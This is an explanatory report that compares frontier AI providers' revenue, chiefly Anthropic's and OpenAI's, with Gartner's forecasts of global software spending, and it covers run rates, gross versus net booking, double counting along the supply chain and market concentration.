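# Frontier AI provider revenue compared with global software spending

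## What is being compared

Frontier AI providers train artificial intelligence models near the limit of current capability and sell access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Their customers range from people who pay a monthly fee for a chatbot to software companies that build products on a rented model. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public only at the end of 2022, but the industry has grown so fast that analysts now compare it with the entire software industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend $1,468 billion on software that year.

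The two providers' combined annualized revenue is thus about 7% of software spending. This percentage is hard to interpret because it compares a recent pace of revenue with a forecast for a calendar year. It also compares two sellers' revenue with all buyers' spending, and part of that revenue comes from other software companies, which pass the cost on to their own customers.

The comparison matters most to the people who finance data centres, because they put up the money years before most of the income arrives. That income must eventually come from customers who pay for AI services. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.) If the revenue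 needed to cover such obligations is a small part of what businesses already spend on software, providers could win it by taking budget from older products. If it approaches all of that spending, buyers would have to find the money elsewhere, for instance in what they pay consultants or their own staff.

### The basic quantities

AI providers sell access to their models in several ways. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, describes three for the company's Claude models. Developers and businesses can connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and pay for what they use, with no minimum commitment. Larger customers can sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate. Individuals can subscribe to an app, for example at $20 a month for Claude Pro.

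Providers meter API use in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens cost the customer one cent. A coding agent, a program that lets the model read files, write changes and run tests by itself, might use two million tokens on one task and cost $20. Metered revenue can therefore rise or fall even if no customers join or leave. It can rise steeply, for example, when existing customers hand over longer tasks.

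Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, which in the United States are called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 to recognised revenue in each of twelve months. Run-rate revenue, which fast-growing companies like to quote, takes revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, and scales it up to a year.

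Reported revenue also depends on whether a provider books sales made through a cloud company gross or net. Suppose a customer buys $100 of model access on a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20. A provider that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while one that books it net records $80 of revenue. Both are left with $80, but the first reports 25% more revenue, and this difference affects any ranking of providers by revenue.

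Software spending is market researchers' estimate of what buyers worldwide pay for software each year. IT services spending covers consulting, outsourcing and similar technology work. Gartner reports these as separate categories, and has others for data centre systems and for infrastructure as a service, which is computing capacity rented from a cloud company. None of its categories includes the wages businesses pay their own programmers. So when a company spends money on an AI tool instead of a contractor, that money may move from services to software, but when it spends money on a tool instead of an employee, that money is new to Gartner's total.

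Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A cloud company that spends $500 million on servers it expects to use for five years pays the cash up front but typically deducts $100 million a year from its profit as depreciation. A provider that rents its computing capacity can avoid much of this expenditure but may take on compute commitments instead, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), some of Anthropic's agreements are "take-or-pay", meaning the company owes the money even if it uses less capacity than it reserved.

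### One payment, several revenues

Money for model access often passes through several firms before it reaches chipmakers. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the research group Epoch AI's data on the industry, separates model developers from application developers that build on other companies' models, such as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon are in another group, and semiconductor companies such as Nvidia are in their own.

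Suppose a business pays $100 for a coding tool. The tool's maker spends $70 of that on model access, the model provider spends $40 of the $70 on computing capacity, and the cloud company supplying that capacity spends $25 of the $40 on chips. The amounts are invented, and the example leaves out the chip maker's own suppliers.

| Firm | Revenue | Paid to the next firm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the coding tool | $100 | $70 | $30 |
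| Model provider | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $25 | none | $25 |
| Sum | $235 | $135 | $100 |

Every firm in the table reports its revenue correctly, but the four figures add up to $235 although the business spent only $100. This is because the original payment includes the provider's $70, which includes the cloud company's $40, which includes the chip maker's $25. The amounts the firms keep add up to $100. Economists call the amount each firm keeps its value added, and the firm pays its wages and other costs out of it before it has any profit.

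The size of the overcount depends on which companies share an owner. If the model provider and the cloud company merged, the $40 between them would become an internal transfer and no longer count as revenue. The sum of revenues would fall to $195, even though the customer would still pay $100 for the same tool. Google is in a similar position because it trains its own models and runs them in its own data centres, so its accounts are not directly comparable with those of a provider that rents capacity.

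The first two rows count some of the same money. A market researcher who counts what the business paid for software records $100. The provider's $70 is part of that amount, so adding it to software spending would count it twice. Dividing the provider's revenue by software spending is valid, but it gives the share of buyers' spending that reaches the provider, which is smaller than the share spent on products that depend on its model. When the business subscribes to the provider's own app instead, the two shares are equal. Real provider revenue includes both kinds of sale.

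Published totals for "AI spending" often combine several stages of the supply chain. According to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026), Gartner's forecast spans infrastructure, software and services, with infrastructure at 59% of the total. Such a total can count the same money twice, once when a business pays for AI software and again when the cloud company behind the software buys servers. This makes it a poor guide to how much final customers pay, though it may be a fair measure of the trade that AI generates among firms.

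The table also leaves out timing. It treats the $25 for chips as paid from this year's receipts, but in practice the cloud company buys the chips first and recovers their cost over several years of rent. During a building boom, chip makers can therefore take in more in a year than all final customers spend on AI in that year. Lenders and shareholders fund the difference, betting that later customers will cover it.

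### Few sellers and few buyers

Seller concentration is how much of the money spent on model access goes to the few largest providers. Economists often summarise it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If three providers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the provider with half the market contributes about two thirds of the total. The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and close to zero when many tiny firms share it.

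Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice shares with the Federal Trade Commission, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so any market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated, even if their shares are equal. The agencies first used the 1,800 threshold in 1982, raised their thresholds in 2010 and later returned to 1,800. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept the current guidelines for the sake of stability.

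The agencies use the index to judge mergers, and a score above 1,800 is legal by itself. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The increase equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares. If the providers with 30% and 20% merged, the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points, from 3,800 to 5,000.

The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. Suppose the three providers sell $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion of model access. If the market is model access alone, the index is 3,800. If the market is all software, with hypothetical sales of $1,000 billion, their shares fall to 5%, 3% and 2%, and together they contribute 38 points. The relevant market depends on what customers could switch to. A programmer who wants a coding agent can switch to another model much more readily than to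 an accounting package.

Customer concentration is the share of a provider's revenue that comes from its few largest customers. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said investors should look for it in the company's filing, along with how much usage customers had committed to by contract. A provider with $1,000 million of revenue might get $200 million from each of two makers of coding tools. If one of them moved to a rival model, the provider would lose a fifth of its revenue, even though total spending on model access had not changed.

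A market can have high seller concentration and low customer concentration, as when three providers serve millions of subscribers. Further down the payment chain the two are linked, because model providers sell to toolmakers and buy from cloud companies. When there are few providers, cloud companies have few large customers for the machines they have built to run frontier models. A lender to a data centre therefore has reason to ask about both kinds of concentration.

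### Why the run rate runs ahead

Run-rate revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than the last twelve months' revenue when a company is growing and equal to it when sales are flat.

A company that earned $100 million in its latest month has a run rate of 12 × $100 million, or $1,200 million. If its monthly revenue tripled over a year at a steady pace, it grew about 9.6% a month, so it earned about $91 million the month before and $83 million the month before that. Its revenue for the latest twelve months adds up to $762 million, and the run rate is 57% higher.

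If monthly revenue grows by the same factor m each month, it grows by a factor g = m¹² over a year. Adding up the twelve months shows that the ratio of run rate to the last twelve months' revenue is 12 × (1 − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/g). The table applies this formula to companies that all earned $100 million in the latest month.

| Growth over a year | Run rate | Last twelve months | Excess of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
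| 20% | $1,200 million | $1,105 million | 9% |
| Doubling | $1,200 million | $891 million | 35% |
| Tripling | $1,200 million | $762 million | 57% |
| Quadrupling | $1,200 million | $687 million | 75% |
| Tenfold | $1,200 million | $515 million | 133% |

Gartner expects software spending to grow by 15.5% in 2026. At that pace, the annualized rate of spending at the end of the year is about 7% higher than the year's total, which is a small enough difference to ignore in a rough comparison. When a company's revenue triples each year, the difference is far too large to ignore.

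Companies also calculate the run rate in different ways. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Other companies multiply a quarter's revenue by four. For the tripling company above, that method gives $1,098 million instead of $1,200 million because it includes two earlier, weaker months. Anthropic cautions that its figure is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, and that it is based on internal data no outside party has verified, EconoTimes reported.

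A run rate also doesn't imply that the revenue will recur. You et al. distinguish "annual recurring revenue", which comes from recurring or otherwise predictable sources, from "annualized revenue", which extrapolates from a shorter period. Commentators blur the two, and Morningstar used ARR, the abbreviation for annual recurring revenue, for Anthropic's run rate, even though that figure includes metered use. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, passed on an anonymous account of a business that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. Annualizing that month's spending would add $6 billion to a run rate.

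Recognised revenue for the past twelve months is not always the better figure to compare with a year of software spending, because a company that triples each year was, on average, much smaller over that period than it is now. Suppose the tripling company earned its $100 million in July. If it kept growing at the same pace through December, its calendar-year revenue would be about $1,204 million, almost exactly the July run rate. An August run rate would overstate the calendar year by about 9%, and a December one by 57%. The error therefore depends on the run rate's date as well as the company's growth, and a mid-year run rate is the easiest to compare with a calendar-year total, provided the growth continues.

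## Company accounts: what the providers earn and from whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two leading American providers whose main business is selling model access, and outsiders know far more about Anthropic's accounts than about OpenAI's. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a prospectus. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) is a late version of it. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Most figures for OpenAI come from what it tells investors, some of whom share the information with journalists.

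### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic booked revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, about twelve times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters figures relayed by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. It booked $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives matching rounded figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 and puts the third quarter of 2025 at $1.4 billion. Kahn reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% from a year earlier. This implies about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025 and leaves about $2.0 billion for the last quarter of that year.

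| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Revenue times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | not available | $5.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | roughly 40% | about $8 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | roughly 130% | $18.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

Growth slowed in the third quarter in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed a decrease of about $600 million to lower prices and contractual discounts. Even without that decrease, revenue would have risen less in the third quarter than in the second.

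Anthropic also announced run rates during the year, several of which were collected by commenters on meetpateltech's post *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, above $30 billion by 6 April and above $47 billion in May. An unnamed source told Reuters that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). EconoTimes reported the latest figure, about $81 billion at 31 October, from Anthropic's filing.

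These announcements can be checked against the accounts, because a quarter's revenue times four should be close to the run rate in the middle of the quarter. Multiplied this way, first-quarter revenue comes to $18.9 billion, which is between the February and April announcements. The second quarter's $46.2 billion is close to the May figure, and the third quarter's $67.8 billion is slightly above the July figure. Anthropic's run rates therefore seem to have been a fair description of its sales at the time, even though no outsider had verified them.

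Growth also appears to have been uneven in the autumn. If Anthropic's revenue run rate had climbed steadily from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, it would have grown 7.6% a month, and third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.5 billion. Actual revenue was about half a billion dollars lower, so sales probably grew more slowly in August and September and then jumped in October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes "a startling one-month surge" and adds that the company warned of slower growth ahead. Reuters' sources expected the run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, which would take growth of about 11% a month in November and December.

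Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was 1.96 times its revenue for that year. Its $81 billion run rate is 2.3 times the $35.3 billion it booked in the twelve months to September 2026.

Business customers who pay for metered use supplied about $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, or roughly 80%, according to Kahn. Subscriptions make up most of the rest. Few metered customers have promised to keep buying, and an analyst quoted by Morningstar called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

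### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. The figure comes from audited accounts that OpenAI did not publish. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, the writer Ed Zitron reported on the accounts and the *Financial Times* verified them.

The quarterly figures for 2026 are less certain. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, the first in which Anthropic's was higher, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That was almost three times its revenue a year earlier, according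 to a Bloomberg report cited by 杨 (2026) in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold over the same year.

Reuters reports that OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026. By August it was about $40 billion, based on the $105 billion that You and Bye estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, minus Anthropic's $65 billion.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
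|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | not available |
| April 2026 | above $30 billion | not available |
| May 2026 | above $47 billion | not available |
| July 2026 | above $65 billion | not available |
| August 2026 | not available | about $40 billion |
| September 2026 | not available | almost $50 billion |
| October 2026 | about $81 billion | not available |
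| November 2026 | not available | about $50 billion |

The last two entries for OpenAI suggest that its growth suddenly stopped. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the November figure was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which must therefore have been near $62 billion. The *Journal*'s anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

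It is hard to tell how suddenly growth stopped, because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate. If it multiplies a month's revenue by twelve, August brought in about $3.3 billion and September a little over $4 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July. Monthly revenue would then have grown by more than 60% in two months and not at all in the next two. That could happen if a popular release was followed by a disappointing one. But OpenAI may instead have annualized a shorter, unusually good period in September, in which case growth before the plateau was more gradual.

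If OpenAI's run rate stayed flat at $50 billion a year, its quarterly revenue would still rise 25% from the third quarter to the fourth, to about $12.5 billion, because revenue was much higher in September than in July.

OpenAI depends less on business customers than Anthropic does. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), an article on a small trade site, cites remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and reports that business customers supplied more than half of the company's revenue for the first time in the third quarter. Consistent with this, OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from enterprise customers doubled during that quarter. The rest of its revenue, close to $5 billion, came mainly from ChatGPT's consumer subscribers and from newer lines such as advertising. OpenAI describes its advertising business as "scaling rapidly" but has not said how large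 it is. Advertisers pay out of marketing budgets, so this revenue has no counterpart in software spending, and comparing OpenAI's revenue with software spending will become less exact as advertising grows.

Some of OpenAI's revenue comes from its shareholders. According to capefearadvisors, Microsoft paid it $303 million in 2025 and the Japanese investment company SoftBank paid $867 million, together about 9% of the year's total. Sales to an investor are weaker evidence of demand than other sales, because the investor gains if the provider looks successful. At 9%, they only slightly weaken the 2025 total as evidence of demand. Nobody has published the equivalent share for 2026.

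### Revenue for the whole of 2026

Gartner's $1,468 billion for software covers a calendar year, so a like-for-like comparison uses the two providers' estimated revenue for the same year. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months. It would add about $20 billion if its run rate stayed at $81 billion through December, or $22 billion to $23 billion if the run rate climbed to $100 billion. Its total for the year would be $53 billion to $56 billion.

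The estimate for OpenAI is rougher because no first-quarter figure is public. Its $20 billion run rate in January suggests revenue of at least $5 billion for that quarter, and the figure was probably no higher than the second quarter's $6.7 billion. With $10 billion for the third quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth, OpenAI's total is between $34 billion and $36 billion.

Together the two companies would book about $90 billion in 2026, or 6% of Gartner's forecast. Their latest run rates add up to $131 billion. The $90 billion figure is more comparable to a year of software spending, while the combined run rate better reflects the providers' level of sales as the year ends. Both totals are also flawed because the two companies count their sales differently.

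### Gross and net booking

Anthropic books sales through cloud companies at the full price (gross), while OpenAI books certain partner sales after deducting the partner's cut (net). Both methods comply with accounting rules, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

Whether a provider reports gross or net revenue depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said this depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal even when a customer buys Claude on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI considers net revenue the more accurate measure for its partner sales.

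The size of the effect on reported revenue depends on how much the cloud company keeps. Suppose customers spend $100 with a provider directly and another $100 through a cloud company.

| Cloud company's cut | Customers pay | Revenue booked gross | Revenue booked net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $200 | $200 | $184 |
| 50% | $200 | $200 | $150 |
| 80% | $200 | $200 | $120 |

The 16% row is close to Anthropic's position. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of every dollar it earns through them, and that such sales were half of its revenue in 2025. Net booking would therefore have reduced that year's revenue by about 8%. If the proportions were the same in the third quarter of 2026, net booking would have reduced that quarter's revenue from $17.0 billion to $15.6 billion.

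OpenAI's partners seem to keep much more than 16% of what customers pay them. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, but in October it emerged that the figure was almost $50 billion. Mills reports that OpenAI had "grossed up" the higher number for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. The adjustment added about $20 billion. If partners kept only 16%, their customers would have had to spend $125 billion a year to produce a $20 billion cut, far more than the grossed-up total. Even if all $70 billion had passed through partners, they would have kept 29% of it. Many ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly, so the partners' real share of their own sales must be higher still.

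One explanation is that a cloud company sells OpenAI's models as its own product and pays OpenAI a fee for each sale, so most of the customer's money would appear in the cloud company's accounts. Reuters' source said the attempt to compare was the main reason for the discrepancy, so part of the $20 billion may have another cause.

The table below gives a rough comparison of the two companies' revenue on both a net and a gross basis. It reduces Anthropic's revenue by 8% for the net basis and raises OpenAI's by 40%, based on the ratio of $70 billion to $50 billion, for the gross basis.

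| Basis | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Both gross | $11.6 billion | $9.4 billion | $17.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Both net | $10.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $15.6 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic leads in both quarters whether revenue is counted net or gross, but the size of its lead varies widely. In the third quarter, it was 70% as reported, 56% with both companies' revenue counted net, and 21% with both counted gross. The adjustments rest on one analysis of Anthropic's 2025 sales and one month of OpenAI's sales, so a ranking based on a 21% lead is not very secure.

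Gross revenue is the right basis for comparison with software spending, because market researchers try to count what buyers pay. You and Bye's $105 billion for August appears to add a gross figure for Anthropic to a net one for OpenAI. Using gross figures for both would raise the total to about $121 billion, or 15% more. Net revenue is more useful for judging whether a provider can pay its own bills, because the provider can't spend the cloud company's cut.

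### Who buys from Anthropic

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, as 程 reports from the prospectus. Anthropic did not name them, and accounting rules do not require companies to name customers, even those that provide a tenth of their sales. Earlier reporting by The Information, which 程 also cites, suggests that Anthropic once depended even more on its two largest customers. When its annualized revenue was about $4 billion, they supplied about $1.2 billion of it, or 30%.

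Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is a reasonable guess because both products resell Anthropic's models as part of their own service, and coding is one of Claude's main uses. Cursor said in 2025 that its higher-priced subscription depended on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other model makers. GitHub began offering Claude within Copilot in 2024.

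A reseller of this kind is riskier than other customers of its size. Cursor also offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Copilot lets users choose among several providers. If Claude became more expensive or fell behind, a toolmaker could make another model the default, which would shift all its users' spending at once. An ordinary business that had built its own software on Claude would have to test and adapt that software before switching. Anthropic might recover part of the loss from a toolmaker's switch, though, if programmers who prefer Claude bought it directly.

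Dependence on single customers had eased by 2026. According to the prospectus, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. In 2025, two customers had supplied almost the same share. The largest customers' share fell because other customers' spending grew even faster than theirs. The five largest spent about $8.3 billion in the nine months, or $1.7 billion each on average, which is three times what either of the two largest customers spent in all of 2025.

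More than 11,900 customers, including the five largest, each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of $2.2 million each. That share is consistent with the accounts, in which revenue for the four quarters to September adds up to $35.3 billion. If the five largest also supplied about a quarter of the twelve-month total, the rest of the group supplied roughly half, at about $1.5 million each.

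The remaining 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of $230 over the twelve months. That is close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month, though the average includes many people who joined partway through the year and small businesses that spent far more. Losing a million of these customers would reduce Anthropic's revenue by less than 1%, compared with about 5% for losing an average top-five customer.

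Customer concentration figures don't measure how much Anthropic depends on the cloud companies that sell Claude. If half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies, it relied on a handful of firms for those sales. Claude is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider. Because Anthropic treats itself as the principal in these sales, it can count each business that buys Claude on Amazon's cloud as a separate customer. If it counted the cloud company as the customer instead, the same sales would make its revenue look highly concentrated. The seriousness of this dependence depends on whether buyers would follow Claude to another seller. Buyers can choose among three large clouds, so Anthropic has some protection if one of them becomes difficult to work with.

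Amazon and Google not only resell Claude but have also invested in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it and train models that compete with Claude. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights, belong mainly to "strategic business partners". The two cloud companies have reason to keep selling Claude because they gain from Anthropic's growth as shareholders, computing suppliers and resellers, but they also have reason to favour their own models, which could lose customers to Claude.

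Much less is known about OpenAI's customers. In 2025, SoftBank accounted for 6.6% of its revenue and Microsoft for 2.3%. Nearly half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and advertisers, so it is probably less exposed than Anthropic to the loss of one business customer, but only a public filing could settle this.

### Providers without comparable accounts

Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined AI revenue. At that ratio, they would have earned about $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported $27 billion between them. Including the Chinese firms therefore only slightly changes the revenue total to be compared with software spending. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because several of the firms release theirs for anyone to download and run. A business that runs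 a downloaded model may pay a cloud company for computing capacity but pay the developer nothing.

The large American technology companies could change it much more, but none of the four discussed here publishes a figure for model access comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud and to individuals by subscription. It also uses them in its search engine, which earns money from advertising. Google Cloud's revenue includes the rent Anthropic pays for computing capacity. Google's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, does not separate these amounts either. According to capefearadvisors, the backlog includes Google's agreement with Anthropic only as part of a total of hundreds of billions of dollars, with no customer named.

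Microsoft sells AI assistants under the Copilot name, often as an add-on to its office software, and sells other companies' models through its cloud. It was also OpenAI's main supplier of computing capacity in 2025. An increase in its AI revenue could come from its own products, from reselling models or from OpenAI's payments for computing capacity. Only part of that revenue comes from final customers buying AI from Microsoft, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

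Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and uses its models largely to improve the apps that carry the advertisements. If a better model leads people to spend more time on Instagram, the benefit appears as advertising revenue, and an outside accountant could not determine how much of that revenue came from the model.

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and also rents out data centres. According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. That is $15 billion a year of AI-related revenue that does not reflect demand for Grok. Adding it to Anthropic's revenue would count some of the same money twice.

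These gaps also affect any measure of seller concentration. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers of model access, their reported revenue for the third quarter would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,300, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Other sellers would lower the index, but even if each were too small to add anything to it, they would need combined revenue of more than $19 billion in the quarter, more than Anthropic's, to bring it below 1,800. They would need even more if one of them were as large as Google may be. The missing figures could change the two companies' shares considerably, but the market would count as highly concentrated under most plausible values.

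## Market forecasts: what the world spends on software and services

Nobody has a complete record of what the world spends on software, so market research firms estimate the total, mainly from what sellers report. Gartner starts with the sales of more than a thousand vendors of IT products and services and supplements them with its own research and secondary sources.

An analyst making an estimate like this has to divide each vendor's revenue among categories. If a company reports $10 billion from "cloud and software", the analyst might assign $6 billion to software and $4 billion to rented computing capacity, using judgement where the company publishes no split. The analyst then adds up the vendors' revenue in each category for a past year and applies an expected growth rate to forecast later years.

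Exchange rates also affect a worldwide total in dollars. Suppose European buyers spend €200 billion on software in each of two years while the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.21. Their spending in dollars grows by 10%, from $220 billion to $242 billion, even though they bought no more software.

Gartner's software category includes applications, such as accounting programs, and infrastructure software, which other programs depend on. Gartner's *Sector Overview* (2026) lists databases, security and networking among the largest kinds of infrastructure software. It puts the whole group at $442 billion in 2024, about 40% of the $1,115 billion that Gartner (2025) counted as software that year. The software category also includes AI models, and *AI model spending to boost European IT spend* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects them to grow 50% in Europe in 2027, faster than any other software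 market there.

Other research firms divide the market differently. IDC (2024) separates cloud software from perpetual licences, which a customer buys once. It expected cloud software revenue to reach about $1,004 billion in 2027 (its page prints "trillion", evidently an error). In *Commercial Software Spend Will Reach $1.7 Trillion By 2029*, Forrester expects "commercial software" spending to reach that total two years after Gartner expects a similar figure for all software. Forrester may be using a narrower definition or forecasting more cautiously.

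### Gartner's figures for 2026 and 2027

Gartner updates its IT forecast every quarter. The table combines its July 2026 release with the October one, as reproduced by Gibson (2026) in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Category | 2026, July forecast | 2026, October forecast | 2027, October forecast | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
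| Software | 1,468 | 1,464 | 1,679 | 14.6% |
| IT services | 1,570 | 1,557 | 1,633 | 4.9% |
| Infrastructure as a service | 287 | 292 | 367 | 25.7% |
| Data centre systems | 822 | 879 | 1,366 | 55.5% |
| Devices | 868 | 847 | 916 | 8.1% |
| Communications services | 1,354 | 1,352 | 1,391 | 2.9% |
| All IT | 6,369 | 6,391 | 7,352 | 15.0% |

Gartner expects software to overtake IT services in 2027 and become the largest category of IT spending. But of the $961 billion by which it expects global IT spending to grow that year, about half is for data centre systems and less than a quarter is for software.

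The $7.35 trillion total for all IT is a poor measure of the budget that providers could win. It counts both the data centre equipment that cloud companies buy and the rent they charge customers to recover its cost. It also includes communications services, which are largely phone and internet bills that AI is unlikely to replace. Spending on software and IT services, about $3.0 trillion combined in 2026, is closer to what customers might redirect to AI. Even this figure probably includes some double counting, since software companies themselves buy databases and consulting.

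### How definitions and revisions move the totals

Gartner's forecast for 2026 IT services spending fell by about $300 billion between April and July 2026, from $1,870 billion to $1,570 billion. The April forecast (Gartner, 2026) was almost the same as the one from the previous October (Gartner, 2025).

Nearly all of the difference comes from a change in categories. The April figure explicitly included infrastructure as a service (IaaS), while the July release listed it separately, at $287 billion. The two July lines add up to $1,857 billion, so Gartner lowered its forecast by only about $13 billion. For 2025, the gap is only $2 billion, with services at $1,716 billion in April and the two July lines totaling $1,714 billion.

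The growth rate for IT services also fell, from 9.0% in the April forecast to 5.3% in July, mainly because the change removed IaaS, which was growing by 29%. The drop does not indicate a collapse in demand for consultants.

The next table adds IaaS back into services to show how the 2026 forecasts actually changed. The early 2026 figures come from CRN's *Top 5 Tech Markets In 2026 As Global Spending Hits $6 Trillion* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

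| Date of forecast | Software | IT services including IaaS | Data centre systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,433 | 1,869 | 582 |
| Early 2026 | about 1,430 | about 1,870 | 653 |
| April 2026 | 1,444 | 1,870 | 788 |
| July 2026 | 1,468 | 1,857 | 822 |
| October 2026 | 1,464 | 1,849 | 879 |

Over the year, Gartner raised its software forecast by about 2% and its data centre forecast by 51%. It therefore predicted customers' spending on software much better than cloud companies' spending on equipment.

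Gartner also revises its estimates for completed years. Its estimate of software spending in 2025 was $1,254 billion in April 2026 and $1,271 billion in July. An error of a few percent in the software total would matter little here, because the choice between gross and net booking alone can change the providers' combined revenue by 15%.

### Why AI spending reaches $4 trillion

In November 2026 Gartner forecast AI spending of $4.05 trillion for 2027, more than twice its forecast for all software. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) gives the breakdown, shown here in billions of dollars.

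| AI market | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 |
| Services | 576 | 746 |
| Software | 458 | 649 |
| Cybersecurity | 51 | 86 |
| Agents and assistants | 30 | 67 |
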